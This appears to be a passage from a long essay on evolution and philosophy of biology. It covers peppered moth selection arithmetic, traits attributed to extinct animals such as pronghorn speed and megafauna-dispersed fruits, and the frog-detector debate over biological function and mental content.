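A simplified model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that each moth carries one copy of the gene, either dark or pale, and that dark moths leave 10 per cent fewer offspring than pale ones. The odds of the dark form, meaning the number of dark moths for each pale one, are then multiplied by 0.9 every year:

odds after n years = starting odds × 0.9ⁿ

The odds of a moth being dark are 9 when 90 per cent of moths are dark and 1/9 when 10 per cent are, so the odds have to fall by a factor of 81. They are multiplied by 0.9 each year, so this takes about 42 years (0.9^42 ≈ 1/81). The share of dark moths takes about 21 years to fall from 90 to 50 per cent and another 21 to reach 10 per cent.

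Real moths carry two copies of the gene, which slows the fall in the share of black moths. If moths mate at random and 90 per cent of them are black, about two-thirds of all pale copies are inside black moths. Clean bark doesn't help those copies spread, because birds see only the black wings. With the same 10 per cent disadvantage, the fall from 90 to 50 per cent takes about 32 years. The fall from 50 to 10 per cent takes another 23, since most pale copies are by then in pale moths, making a total of about 55 years.

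On the Wirral, the simple model gives an average disadvantage of about 14 per cent a year, and the model with dominance gives about 18 per cent. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* quotes Cook's estimates for 26 British sites, which range from 2 to 21 per cent and average 11.

Dominance matters even more for the rise. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that the dark form in Manchester went from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in 50 generations, and calculated that black moths must have left 50 per cent more offspring than pale ones. The one-copy model needs an advantage of only 20 per cent. The two estimates differ mostly because of the end of the rise, when nearly all the remaining copies of the pale gene variant are in black moths and birds can hardly remove them. Haldane's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the dark form reached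 99 per cent or, say, 95, and the old records don't show which. Cook and Turner consider an advantage of 15 to 30 per cent more plausible.

The hidden pale copies also made the reversal possible. In a population that is 99 per cent black, one in ten copies of the gene is still the pale version, so the pale form could return without a new mutation. The dark version cannot persist unseen in this way, because a moth with even one dark copy is black. If the last black moths on the Wirral die out and the soot comes back, the dark form will have to arrive from elsewhere or arise again by mutation.

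### Whether anything besides birds mattered

Some early naturalists thought that pollution darkened the moths directly. Haldane answered that if it did, pale moths could not breed true, yet breeders had shown that they did. Hooper suggested that bats might be responsible. Majerus released equal numbers of both forms at night and watched bats eat 211 pale moths and 208 dark ones.

Another proposal was that moths with one dark and one pale copy of the gene were hardier than those with two dark copies. This would explain why the pale form never quite vanished from Manchester. On the Wirral, about 40 per cent of black moths had one copy of each in 1959, and nearly all did by 2002. If these mixed moths were hardier, the black form's disadvantage should have shrunk over that time, but Cook and Turner found that it tended to grow, perhaps because the bark was becoming cleaner.

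The dark form could also have had an advantage or disadvantage unrelated to colour. In tea geometrids, which live in dense bushes where neither form is well hidden, Liu and colleagues found that dark moths produced fewer offspring than grey ones at 22 and 25 °C. A similar disadvantage in the peppered moth might have hastened the dark form's decline, though nobody has firmly established one. A fixed advantage or disadvantage cannot explain both the rise and the fall of the dark form, so only an influence that changed direction with the pollution could replace birds as the main explanation.

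Migration also affected how common each form was in a particular place. Newly hatched caterpillars drift on silk threads in the wind, and adult males fly between populations. In some unpolluted areas the dark form made up as much as 80 per cent of the population, even though experiments there found that it survived less well. Migration from industrial districts can explain this without the dark form having any hidden advantage. It also means that 18 per cent may be too high for the Wirral, because pale moths were common a few kilometres away and some probably moved in. But predation by birds remains the best explanation for why the dark form spread in polluted districts and declined when the air became cleaner.

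### The same score and a different best colour

From the first black moths in Manchester to the last on the Wirral, a moth could breed only if birds missed it for long enough. In the formula for fit, z is the darkness of the wing and θ is the darkness that birds are most likely to miss. Soot raised θ and clean air lowered it again, but the rule that decided which moths bred stayed the same. The moth is therefore a useful example in arguments over what evolution optimises, because someone who looked only at the winning colours could conclude that this rule had changed twice. A black moth is poorly camouflaged on a pale, lichen-covered branch because its colour was selected on sooty bark, which has mostly gone.

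θ depends on the predator's eyesight as well as the bark, because a moth hidden from one kind of eye may be visible to another. The pale moth's white scales reflect ultraviolet light and its black scales absorb it, so a bird sees speckles in ultraviolet too. Crust-like lichens reflect ultraviolet in a similar way, but leafy lichens absorb it. A pale moth on a leafy lichen might therefore look well hidden to a person but be easy for a bird to find.

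Tigers look bright orange to most people, but the deer they ambush among green plants cannot reliably tell orange from green. Deer, like most mammals, have only two types of colour receptor, where people usually have three. Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, asked people to find coloured targets in pictures of forest and desert, some with normal colours and others altered to imitate two-receptor vision. A neural network used the search times to estimate how hard every possible colour would be to find. In the forest, people took about 0.77 seconds to find the best-hidden colours in the normal pictures and about 0.95 seconds in the altered ones.

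The searchers were people looking at simulated pictures, without a deer's lifetime of practice at seeing this way. The tiger appears only in an illustration, where its coat blends into the background once the colours are altered. Fennell and colleagues infer that tigers have had little to gain from turning green. It would also be difficult, since mammals make only black and yellow-red pigments, and the sloth's greenish colour comes from algae. If deer evolved a third colour receptor, an orange coat could become a handicap even if the forest stayed the same.

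## Traits explained by animals that no longer exist

Snow and sooty bark can still be found or imitated, so researchers could put animals on them and count the survivors. Other traits may have evolved alongside animals that have since died out. The two best-known proposals concern the large mammals that vanished from the Americas around the end of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. The zoologist John Byers argued that extinct predators made the pronghorn faster than it now needs to be. The ecologist Daniel Janzen and the palaeoecologist Paul Martin argued that extinct plant-eaters shaped some tropical fruits that few living animals can swallow.

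Both arguments have the same form. A trait uses substantial resources and has no apparent use in the present environment, but it would have been useful in an earlier one, so selection probably produced it there. Any of these steps can be wrong. The trait may use few resources or have a use nobody has noticed, and the earlier environment may have lacked the animal the argument requires.

### The pronghorn's surplus speed

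The pronghorn (*Antilocapra americana*) looks like an antelope and lives on the plains and deserts of western North America. Most accounts put its top speed at about 100 km/h, second only to the cheetah, and it also has great stamina. Lindstedt, Hokanson and colleagues (1991), in *Running energetics in the pronghorn antelope*, cite a run of 11 kilometres in ten minutes. They calculated that an animal of its size should need 3.2 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per second to run at 65 km/h, and 5.1 to run at 100 km/h. A typical 32-kilogram mammal can take up only 1.5. Pronghorns must therefore either use less oxygen to run than other mammals do or take in far more. The team measured their uptake and found it high enough to support over 70 km/h, although pronghorns have no breathing structures that other mammals lack.

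The pronghorn's main predators for the last ten thousand years have been wolves and coyotes, which reach at most about 72 km/h according to HistoryNet. In *American Pronghorn*, Byers (1997) argued that pronghorns became fast because they shared the grasslands for nearly four million years with running hyenas, lions and cheetah-like cats. He explained their herding the same way, since no living predator seems dangerous enough to make herding worthwhile.

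Only the pronghorn's surplus speed, beyond what it needs to escape living predators, requires an extinct predator to explain it. Wolves would endanger a pronghorn that could run no faster than 50 km/h, so selection still favours running faster than that. The size of the surplus is uncertain because Lindstedt and colleagues call the top speed of 100 km/h "alleged", and other estimates range from 65 to 113 km/h. Speed also does not protect every pronghorn, since much slower predators threaten fawns, and females in the fawning season, according to National Geographic's *Of Pronghorn and Predators*.

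If Byers is right, the surplus speed should have appeared after fast predators did, and at least one of those predators should have been able to catch pronghorns. The main rival explanation is that running limbs evolved because grassland was replacing forest. Long, slender legs make travel more efficient, which helps an animal that has to cover open ground whether or not anything is chasing it. In that case, running limbs should have appeared as grassland spread, even where there were no fast predators.

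### Running limbs before the American cheetah

Fabian Hardy, Anne Kort and their colleagues investigated when pronghorn speed evolved, using fossils from California's Mojave Desert that are 12.5 to 8 million years old. Forest there was breaking up into woodland and dry grassland at the time. They studied the astragalus, an ankle bone whose proportions often reflect running ability in living hoofed mammals. Scott reports in *Fossils Show Pronghorn Speed Predates the American Cheetah by 5 Million Years* that they expected the bone to become better suited to running as the land opened, but it stayed the same. The pronghorn's early relatives were about the size of a long-legged beagle and already had ankles proportioned like a modern pronghorn's.

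The oldest likely fossil of the American cheetah (*Miracinonyx*) comes from a site in Idaho that is between 4.2 and 3.1 million years old. Even if the fossil is 4.2 million years old, the youngest of the Mojave bones is nearly four million years older. Running hyenas reached North America about five million years ago, which is also too late to explain why the pronghorn family first evolved to run.

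These predators could still have made a running animal faster. An ankle bone is not a measure of top speed, and a beagle-sized animal with a pronghorn's ankles may have been much slower than a pronghorn. *The differentiated impacts and constraints of allometry, phylogeny, and environment*, a study of the same bone in ruminants, explains that ancestry and body mass also affect the shape of bones. The sample may also be very small. Nautilus' *How the Fastest Land Animal in North America Got Its Need* reports that two fossil bones were compared with those of 38 modern mammals. If that is correct, it is weak evidence that nothing changed over several million years.

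The result also counts against the grassland explanation, at least over this period, because ankles did not change as the land opened. Kort argues that mammals had been adapting to running since about 30 million years ago, so the change may have come earlier. *No evidence for parallel evolution of cursorial limb adaptations* found no general trend towards longer legs among South America's native hoofed mammals, which also lived through the spread of open country. South America had no cats or dogs for most of that time, which is consistent with predators having played a role in North America, although the two continents differed in many other ways.

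### What the American cheetah chased

The later species of American cheetah, *Miracinonyx trumani*, had long, slender legs like those of the living cheetah. Switek (2013) objected that the idea of it chasing down pronghorns was based on its appearance, with little hard evidence. Figueirido, Pérez-Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *The brain of the North American cheetah-like cat Miracinonyx trumani*, checked the resemblance by scanning a skull from Natural Trap Cave in Wyoming.

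In living cheetahs, the sinuses make up more than 25 per cent of the skull's volume and may help to cool the brain during a sprint. The American cat's sinuses made up between 15 and 20 per cent, as in pumas. Its brain was also closer in shape to a puma's, and it could fully retract its claws, unlike a cheetah. Figueirido and colleagues concluded that it was probably less specialised for fast chases than living cheetahs. But they had only one skull, and acknowledged that a colder climate could explain the smaller sinuses and that larger prey could explain the claws. Figueirido still thinks the cat was fast. In Discover's *Evolution of Speed*, he said it may have reached 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), though without the pronghorn's endurance.

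That lack of endurance is a problem for the proposal. Living cheetahs chase their prey for an average of 173 metres. Pronghorns hunted this way would benefit from quick acceleration and a high top speed, but would gain little from being able to keep running for 11 kilometres. Stamina would help against a predator that chased for longer, as the running hyenas may have done, or on long journeys without predators.

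There is better evidence that the cat ate pronghorns. Chemical traces in bones from Natural Trap Cave suggest that pronghorns made up about 40 per cent of its diet, and that it also ate horses, bison and sheep. The estimate comes from five cats and two pronghorns. UC Santa Cruz's *Not a cheetah* (2026) describes a genetic and chemical study of fossils from Wyoming and the Yukon. The cats in the Yukon probably specialised in fish such as salmon, while those further south were generalists.

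The university presents the cat's close kinship with the puma as evidence against the old view. But earlier work had already established that kinship, and a relative of the puma could have evolved to run fast. A diet of salmon in the Yukon is also weak evidence of how the cat hunted in Wyoming. In Cowboy State Daily's *Scientists Say Pronghorn Got Their Speed Eluding American Cheetahs Across Wyoming* (2026), the palaeontologist Julie Meachen still describes a cat that did "quite a bit of chasing", though its diet varied from place to place.

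*Tetrameryx*, an extinct relative about the size of the pronghorn that also lived in the Pleistocene, offers another possible test. It had sturdier limbs and probably ran more slowly, according to the National Park Service's *Tule Springs Pronghorn*. If fast predators were enough to produce extreme speed, *Tetrameryx* should have become fast too, unless it lived in thicker cover or had another defence. The pronghorn most likely inherited its running build from Miocene ancestors, more than about five million years ago. Later predators may have made it faster, but the Mojave bones are too old to show whether they did.

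### The fruits the gomphotheres ate

Janzen and Martin began *Neotropical Anachronisms* (1982) with fruit that falls in large numbers and rots beneath the parent tree. Their examples, mainly from Costa Rica, included the guanacaste tree (*Enterolobium cyclocarpum*), which drops thick, ear-shaped pods, and the jícaro (*Crescentia alata*), which drops round, hard-shelled fruit. Sweet pulp benefits a tree by attracting animals that carry its seeds away, but few animals seemed to be eating these fruits.

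More than 15 genera of large plant-eaters disappeared from Central America about ten thousand years ago. They included horses, giant ground sloths and gomphotheres (relatives of elephants). Janzen and Martin proposed that these animals swallowed the fruits and left the seeds in their dung some distance away. If so, similar animals today should eat the fruits and pass living seeds. The trees should also have lost ground after the extinctions and regained some of it when the Spanish brought horses and cattle. If rodents had always dispersed the seeds, there would be no reason to expect that recovery.

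Janzen fed guanacaste pods to horses and cattle, which ate them readily and passed some of the seeds alive. Horses also crack jícaro fruits with their front teeth. Such trials do not always succeed. The Osage orange (*Maclura pomifera*), a North American tree with heavy green fruits, grew only in a small area around Texas, Oklahoma and Arkansas when Europeans arrived, and it is often suggested as a plant that lost its dispersers. Boone and colleagues concluded in 2015 that living horses and elephants do not spread its seeds effectively. An extinct animal might have done better, but the trial does not support the idea that one did.

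In 1985 the ecologist Henry Howe objected that Janzen and Martin had not defined their class of fruits clearly enough to test, and that living animals disperse many of the species they listed. In 2008 Guimarães, Galetti and Jordano defined the class based on fruits that elephants eat. A fruit qualifies if it is 4 to 10 centimetres across with up to five large seeds, or more than 10 centimetres across with many small ones. They found 103 such species in the American tropics. The definition made the class testable, although a fruit of the right size could still have evolved for other reasons.

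Doughty and colleagues (2016) used range maps to test the prediction that these trees' ranges had shrunk. They compared 63 South American tree species thought to have relied on giant mammals to disperse their seeds with 194 species dispersed by other animals. The first group's ranges were 26 per cent smaller on average. This fits the prediction, but maps of present ranges cannot show that the ranges shrank, because trees with large seeds may always have had smaller ranges.

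A worldwide study of palms by Lim and colleagues (2020) gives less support to Janzen and Martin's proposal. Fruits were larger where fruit-eating mammals were larger, but the mammals alive today predicted fruit size better than those of the late Pleistocene did. Either most palms have adjusted since the extinctions, or the extinct large mammals mattered less to them than the proposal suggests. The proposal could still hold for a few species.

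The most direct evidence comes from the extinct animals themselves. Mastodon dung preserved in Florida contains the seeds of wild gourds, which are too bitter for many small mammals. In 2025 González-Guarda and colleagues reported remains of fleshy fruits on the teeth of a Chilean gomphothere, *Notiomastodon*, and identified the Chilean palm as a likely source. These finds show that the animals ate such fruits, but not that the fruits evolved because of it.

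### Other dispersers and ecological fitting

Agoutis, rodents about the size of a large rabbit, bury seeds to eat later. Patrick Jansen and colleagues (2012) attached radio transmitters to the seeds of a Panamanian palm that researchers had thought depended on extinct giant animals to spread its seeds. Agoutis repeatedly dug up one another's stores and reburied the seeds, in one case 36 times. The team estimated that 35 per cent of the seeds travelled more than 100 metres and that 14 per cent of the buried ones survived until the next year's crop.

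Agoutis therefore disperse the palm's seeds today, and large seeds help the palm because agoutis find them worth burying. This can explain how such a plant survived for ten thousand years without gomphotheres. It does not show that agoutis shaped the fruit, since gomphotheres may have carried the seeds when both animals were present. But for plants like this one, the argument that extinct animals shaped the fruit can no longer start from the claim that the fruit has no present use.

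Janzen himself identified another difficulty in a 1985 essay, *On Ecological Fitting*. In *ecological fitting*, an organism does well in new conditions, or with a new partner, because of traits that evolved under other conditions. Cattle, for example, come from the Old World and had no part in the evolution of the guanacaste tree, yet they eat its pods and spread its seeds. A good match between a fruit and an animal can therefore arise without a shared history.

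This limits what a feeding trial can prove. When a horse passes living seeds, the trial shows that an animal with a horse's mouth and gut can disperse the tree. Horses lived in Central America before the extinctions, so they may have helped to shape the fruit, but cattle, which did not live there then, give much the same result. The fruit could also have evolved in an ancestor of the tree, with different dispersers. To choose between these histories, researchers need to know when and where the fruit became large and which animals lived there at the time.

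### How fast unused traits disappear

A trait that stops being useful does not disappear at once. Selection no longer removes harmful mutations from its genes, so they can accumulate. Cats cannot taste sweetness, and UC Santa Cruz reports that all the cat lineages in its study also lacked a working gene for a sour-taste receptor, which an animal that lives on meat may not need. This kind of decay is slow. If one in 100,000 working copies of an unused gene breaks each generation, about 97 per cent still work after 3,000 generations.

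Selection can remove the trait much faster if the trait reduces the number of offspring an animal leaves. Suppose that one animal in a thousand carries a variant of the trait that lets it leave 1 per cent more offspring than the others. In the one-copy model from the peppered moth, the variant's odds grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and it reaches half the population after about 694 generations. The table converts this into years for an animal with a four-year generation, roughly like the pronghorn, and for a tree with a hundred-year generation.

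| Advantage of the cheaper version | Generations to reach half | Years, four-year generation | Years, hundred-year generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 290 | 7,200 |
| 1% | 694 | 2,800 | 69,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,910 | 28,000 | 691,000 |

Speed depends on many genes, so pronghorns would slow down gradually, but how long their surplus speed lasts still depends on how much it reduces reproduction. If it reduced a pronghorn's offspring by 1 per cent, most of it should have disappeared since the extinctions. If the reduction were 0.1 per cent, much of it could remain. Byers's argument starts from a trait that seems to be a disadvantage, but it works only if the disadvantage is small or the speed still has some use. Trees have longer generations, so a fruit that reduced a guanacaste's offspring by 1 per cent could persist for tens of thousands of years.

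An organ that is no longer useful can still take a lot of energy to maintain. Moran and colleagues (2015) estimated that seeing takes about 15 per cent of the resting energy of a one-gram Mexican tetra, a species whose cave populations have lost their eyes. In a dark cave with little food, a fish that doesn't grow eyes saves that energy.

Long-lived plants can change quickly too, if selection is strong enough. In Brazil's Atlantic forest, Galetti and colleagues (2013) compared 22 populations of a palm whose seeds toucans and other large birds disperse. The seeds were smaller where those birds had disappeared, and the change had probably taken less than a century. Small birds that could swallow the smaller seeds remained, so selection could favour palms that produced them. A guanacaste with slightly smaller pods would gain no such benefit, because the pods would still be too big for a bird.

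### Testing an appeal to a vanished environment

A proposal that a lost environment shaped a trait needs evidence of that environment other than the trait itself, such as fruit on a gomphothere's teeth. It would be circular to infer the American cheetah's speed from the pronghorn's and then use the cat to explain why the pronghorn is fast, so evidence from the cat's own skull and diet matters.

The proposal must also rule out some observation that a rival explanation allows. If American cheetahs gave the pronghorn family its running build, the build should have appeared after the cats, but the Mojave fossils count against this. Someone could instead propose an undiscovered predator that lived ten million years ago, but unless it left fossils or some other trace, no find could refute that explanation.

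The claim that later predators added the surplus speed can still be tested with leg bones of pronghorn ancestors from the last five million years. Comparing the bones by date, after correcting for body size, would show whether the limbs became more specialised for running after the fast predators arrived. If the limbs had already reached their modern proportions by then, Byers's explanation would lose most of its support. If they began to change only after the predators arrived, the spread of grass would be an unlikely cause, because the landscape had already been open for a long time.

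## A frog that snaps at pellets

Biologists disagree about which animals shaped the pronghorn's speed and the guanacaste's pods, but the leopard frog (*Rana pipiens*) still lives among the insects its ancestors ate. It snaps at small dark things that move, and in its natural surroundings enough of these are insects to keep it fed. It will also snap at a pellet that somebody moves past it. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake. The answer depends on what selection favoured the frog's detector for, and even a complete record of the past might not settle that.

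Philosophers usually pretend that the frog eats only flies, which keeps the example simple. Artiga (2011) admits in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that this is false.

### What the frog's eye responds to

Physiologists used to study the frog's optic nerve by shining small spots of light into the eye. H. K. Hartline found that some nerve fibres fire when a spot appears, some when it disappears and some at both moments. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues suspected that spots were a misleading test, because the eye might already be picking out patterns that matter to a frog. They held a frog still in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere 36 centimetres across. They used a magnet on the outside to move discs, squares and strips over the inner surface, while an electrode recorded from the optic nerve or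 from its endings in the brain.

They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. One such fibre might cover a patch of the scene 7 degrees wide. If a dark square 8 degrees across entered this patch edge first, the fibre did not fire, but if a corner came first, it did. Jerky movement produced a stronger response than smooth movement. If the object stopped inside the patch, the fibre went on firing until a moment of darkness stopped it.

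Lettvin and his colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass about 18 centimetres from the frog's eye, and the convexity detector did not respond. When they moved an object about 3 millimetres wide over the picture, the detector fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, it did not fire. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but the objects in the experiment were shapes on magnets, so "speck perceivers" fits the recordings equally well.

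The frog likewise leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. Lettvin and colleagues found that cells deeper in the brain behave quite differently from those in the eye, so the snap does not depend on a single fibre. The philosophers' single "detector" therefore stands for whatever combination of cells makes the frog snap.

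### Function as a past effect

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. According to the selected-effects account, its function is to pump, because past pumping explains why animals have hearts today. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, quotes a version by the philosopher Karen Neander, in which an organ's function is the effect by which earlier organs of its type increased their owners' inclusive fitness and so caused selection to favour the genes behind them. On this version, a worker bee's sting can have the function of defending the hive, even though the queen's offspring benefit. The account also distinguishes functions from lucky benefits, and under it a diseased heart can still have a function it cannot perform.

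It is less clear how the account applies to things that a process keeps without copying. Waves wear away soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones, so a rock's hardness might have to count as having the function of resisting erosion. The philosopher Justin Garson, who extended the account to such processes, avoids this result by arguing that the rocks don't form a population, because they hardly affect one another's survival. Bourrat rejects that defence and accepts that the hardness has a function, though an uninteresting one. Without copying, improvements cannot spread and build on one another, so the process could never produce anything like an eye.

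Some philosophers explain what mental states are about in the same way. They hold that the content of a state depends at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A theory of content has to allow for error. For example, the encyclopedia explains that a state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. Functions seem to allow for error because a state could have the function of signalling flies and still sometimes occur when there is no fly.

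Artiga sets out a common form of the theory in two steps. A state R represents a condition S if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S holds. The mechanism has that function if there was selection for it because it produced R when S held. This requires R to have gone along with S, at least loosely:

P(S | R) > P(S)

The left-hand side is the probability of S when R occurs, and the right-hand side is the probability of S in general. Suppose a fly is within reach 1% of the time in general, and 70% of the time when the detector fires. Since 0.7 is greater than 0.01, "fly" passes. "Food" passes with the same figures, because here flies are the only food. "Small dark moving thing" passes even more easily, because one is there nearly every time the detector fires. Signalling any of these would have helped the frog to eat, so the theory allows all three as contents.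 Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy problem*. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines a theory as having this problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense would allow one.

Choosing the description that makes the detector most reliable doesn't settle what it signals. If eating a fly benefits the frog ten times as much as a snap harms it, snapping is a net benefit whenever more than one snap in ten catches a fly. Selection can therefore keep a signal that is usually wrong, so the detector's excellent record with dark specks doesn't prove that it signals specks.

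### Food, flies or moving specks

Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main theories of this kind, looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the signal triggers the tongue, and the gut receives what the tongue brings back. On her account, the signal represents whatever must be true for the consumer to perform its function. The tongue and gut can nourish the frog only if what the tongue catches is food. Whether it is dark makes no difference to them, since a dark pellet doesn't nourish the frog. The signal therefore means that food is there, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

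A popular argument reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a different past. Frogs would not have evolved the detector if small dark moving specks had been pellets, and they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. So the link with flies seems to matter more than the link with specks, and Kim Sterelny concluded that the signal means "fly". Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro extended the argument. They reasoned that frogs would not have evolved a way to catch flies if flies had not been food, so the signal is about food.

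According to Artiga, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that the argument can be taken further. If food had not increased fitness, selection would not have favoured catching it either, so the signal should mean "something that increases fitness". The same reasoning applies to every signal produced by selection, so signals for food and for a mate would mean the same thing, which is absurd. Millikan's appeal to the consumer gives a better reason to stop at food, because digesting food is the particular way a gut increases fitness.

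Millikan's description, "food", has a different weakness, because it leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving, which explain why a frog snaps at a pellet and starves among motionless insects. *How Frogs See the World* proposes that a theory of content should fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do, and argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because of that omission.

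In Neander's theory, a simple perceptual state represents something if the state has the function of being *caused* by it. The frog's eye responds to a fly's size, darkness and movement, but not to its nutrients. Those properties made the detector fire in the frogs that selection favoured, so the detector has the function of responding to them. Neander worked the theory out in detail for toads, whose brains contain cells that respond to anything with the general form of a worm, whether or not it is prey. She can accept that food explains why the detector spread, because responding to specks can be how the detector helps to feed the frog, just as pumping is how the heart helps to supply the body with oxygen.

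On Neander's view, the frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. It can still misperceive, for example if a damaged cell fires when nothing is there, but misperception is much rarer than on Millikan's view. Some cases are hard to classify. Convexity detectors hardly respond to a pale object unless it stands out enough to cast a slight shadow at its edge. When a detector does respond, it has either mistaken a pale object for a dark one or correctly registered the shadow.

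Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on an organism's history face a persistent tension between giving a state one definite content and leaving room for error. A description of the content is easier to defend the closer it comes to whatever sets off the detector, but it also allows fewer mistakes. If the signal meant only "something that makes this detector fire", it could never be wrong.

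### Fodor's case against any answer

Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's history favours neither description. In a pond where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks catch the same flies, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Similarly, it could not separate "go to the light" from "go to the sea" in turtle hatchlings on a dark beach.

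The two frogs would differ only in other circumstances. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines a world where most of the specks are airgun pellets, which he calls "bee bees". If we say that there was selection for catching flies, we are partly saying that frogs with this snapping habit would not have done well in that world. Fodor then asks what could make such a claim true, and finds two candidates.

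An intention can settle which of two linked traits is being selected for, but natural selection has no intentions. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias for the market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots because price is what she has in mind, so she would breed short-rooted zinnias if they sold better.

The other candidate is a law about which traits win, and Fodor doubted that any such law exists. Being green helps an animal on a green background and harms it on a brown one. Large size helps some animals and small size helps others. He was prepared to "wager moderate sums" that there is no third candidate. If he was right, there is no fact about whether selection favoured frogs for catching flies or for catching specks.

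Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini applied the argument to all traits in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. They held that there cannot be selection for one of these traits without selection for the other, because the same animals have both. They accepted that science can separate causes in other cases. For example, one can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. They even accepted that only one of two paired traits may cause an animal to reproduce more, but they denied that natural selection can distinguish that trait from the other.

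Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that selection for a trait depends on what the trait causes, so anyone who grants that the heart's pumping makes animals reproduce more, and that its thumping does not, has granted that there is selection for pumping alone. An experimenter could muffle the heart while it goes on pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which animals survive. Geneticists can do the same with two genes that always occur together, by disabling each in turn and then both. These experiments work even if the traits never separate in nature, because they reveal causes that were already operating.

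Fodor came close to conceding this when he accepted that the structure of Sober's toy determines which of two properties it sorts by, even if the two always occur together. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asked why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. The frog's gut is such a mechanism, since it can digest a fly but not a pellet, even in a pond where no pellet has ever appeared.

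Sober also rejected the argument about laws. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, yet there is a law of gravity that covers them all. His biological example was R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose that 75 males and 25 females mate at random and leave 100 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has 1.33 offspring and the average female has 4. If daughters take no more resources to rear than sons, a parent that has only daughters can expect three times as many grandchildren as one that has only sons. There is selection for producing daughters as long as males are in the majority. This holds for any population, real or imaginary, that meets the conditions, so it is the kind of generalisation that Fodor said was missing.

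Fodor had compared adaptation to getting rich, because people get rich in too many ways for there to be a theory of it. Sober agreed that instances of selection have little of substance in common, but he pointed out that physics has separate laws for gravity and electricity and a common law for how forces affect moving bodies. Similarly, biologists can have one model for sex ratios and another for altruism.

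Fisher's model is harder to fit into the selected-effects account of function. Christie, Brusse and colleagues observe that philosophers developed the account with a simple picture of selection in mind, in which traits spread because they benefit the organisms that have them. In Fisher's model, the benefit of producing daughters depends on the mix of sons and daughters that other parents produce, and it disappears once the sexes are equally common. Bourrat thinks it is unclear how far the account extends to this kind of selection.

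Sober's reply defeats the general argument, but it does not by itself settle what the frog's signal means. Frogs given only moving pellets will snap at them and starve, so snapping was worthwhile because it provided nourishment. Frogs will not snap at motionless flies, so movement is one of the things that trigger the detector. Both results are facts about causes, the first about what benefited the frog and the second about what triggered the snap, and neither depends on how often flies and specks coincided in the pond. Fodor was wrong to conclude that there are no such facts, but they do not determine which of the two causes the signal is about.

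### Whether the answers compete

Goode and Griffiths argued in *Biology and Philosophy* that no one has to choose. Artiga retells their example of the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Sober's distinction applies here, since there was selection for warmth and not for weight. A heavy coat that was not warm would not have spread. But it would be a mistake to ask whether there was selection for warmth or for increased fitness, because the coat increased fitness by being warm.

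They argued that the descriptions of the frog are related in the same way. Neuroanatomists can describe the detector as responding to moving dark specks, ecologists as responding to flies, and population geneticists as responding to things that increase fitness. Each description is right at its own level of explanation. Goode and Griffiths called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

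Artiga objects that if the content of the frog's signal depends on which science is describing it, then it depends on the interests of observers, and the theory no longer explains representation as a natural fact. He also denies that the properties belong to different levels. Red and coloured do, because nothing can be red without being coloured, so nobody could test whether a toy selects balls for being red or for being coloured. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, and a speck can move without being food. Because one property can occur without the other in these cases, a biologist can use Sober's test to compare them.

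Even so, Artiga thinks the argument from an imagined past fails because it departs from Sober's test in another way. Sober's test changes a ball's colour or size but not the toy. The story about red triangles replaces the frog's detector with a different one, so we learn little from it about the detector frogs actually have.

Artiga's point about levels is convincing, but the descriptions can be complementary without being levels. They can refer to successive steps in one process, in which a moving speck sets off the detector, the tongue catches a fly and the gut digests food. These steps occur in that order regardless of the observer's interests, which also weakens his first objection. Only the choice of which step to call the content would depend on the observer. That may be acceptable for a frog, but it is harder to accept for a person, who can think of something as a fly without thinking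 of it as food. Artiga warns that a philosopher who tolerates indeterminacy in frogs will have trouble avoiding it in more complex minds.

### Whether the frog makes a mistake

Suppose somebody fills the pond with moving pellets. All the theories predict that the frog will go hungry, but they differ on whether its signal is correct. The table compares three small dark moving objects.

| What the signal means | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
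|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Fly | Correct | Error | Error |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| No fact of the matter | Correct on any reading | Undecided | Undecided |

If the signal meant "fly", the frog would be making an error each time it fed on a different insect, such as a beetle. For Millikan, the signal means food, so the frog has misperceived the pellet. But for Neander, it means a small dark moving thing, so the frog has perceived the pellet correctly and responded in a way that no longer brings food.

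### Mismatch as a failure of function

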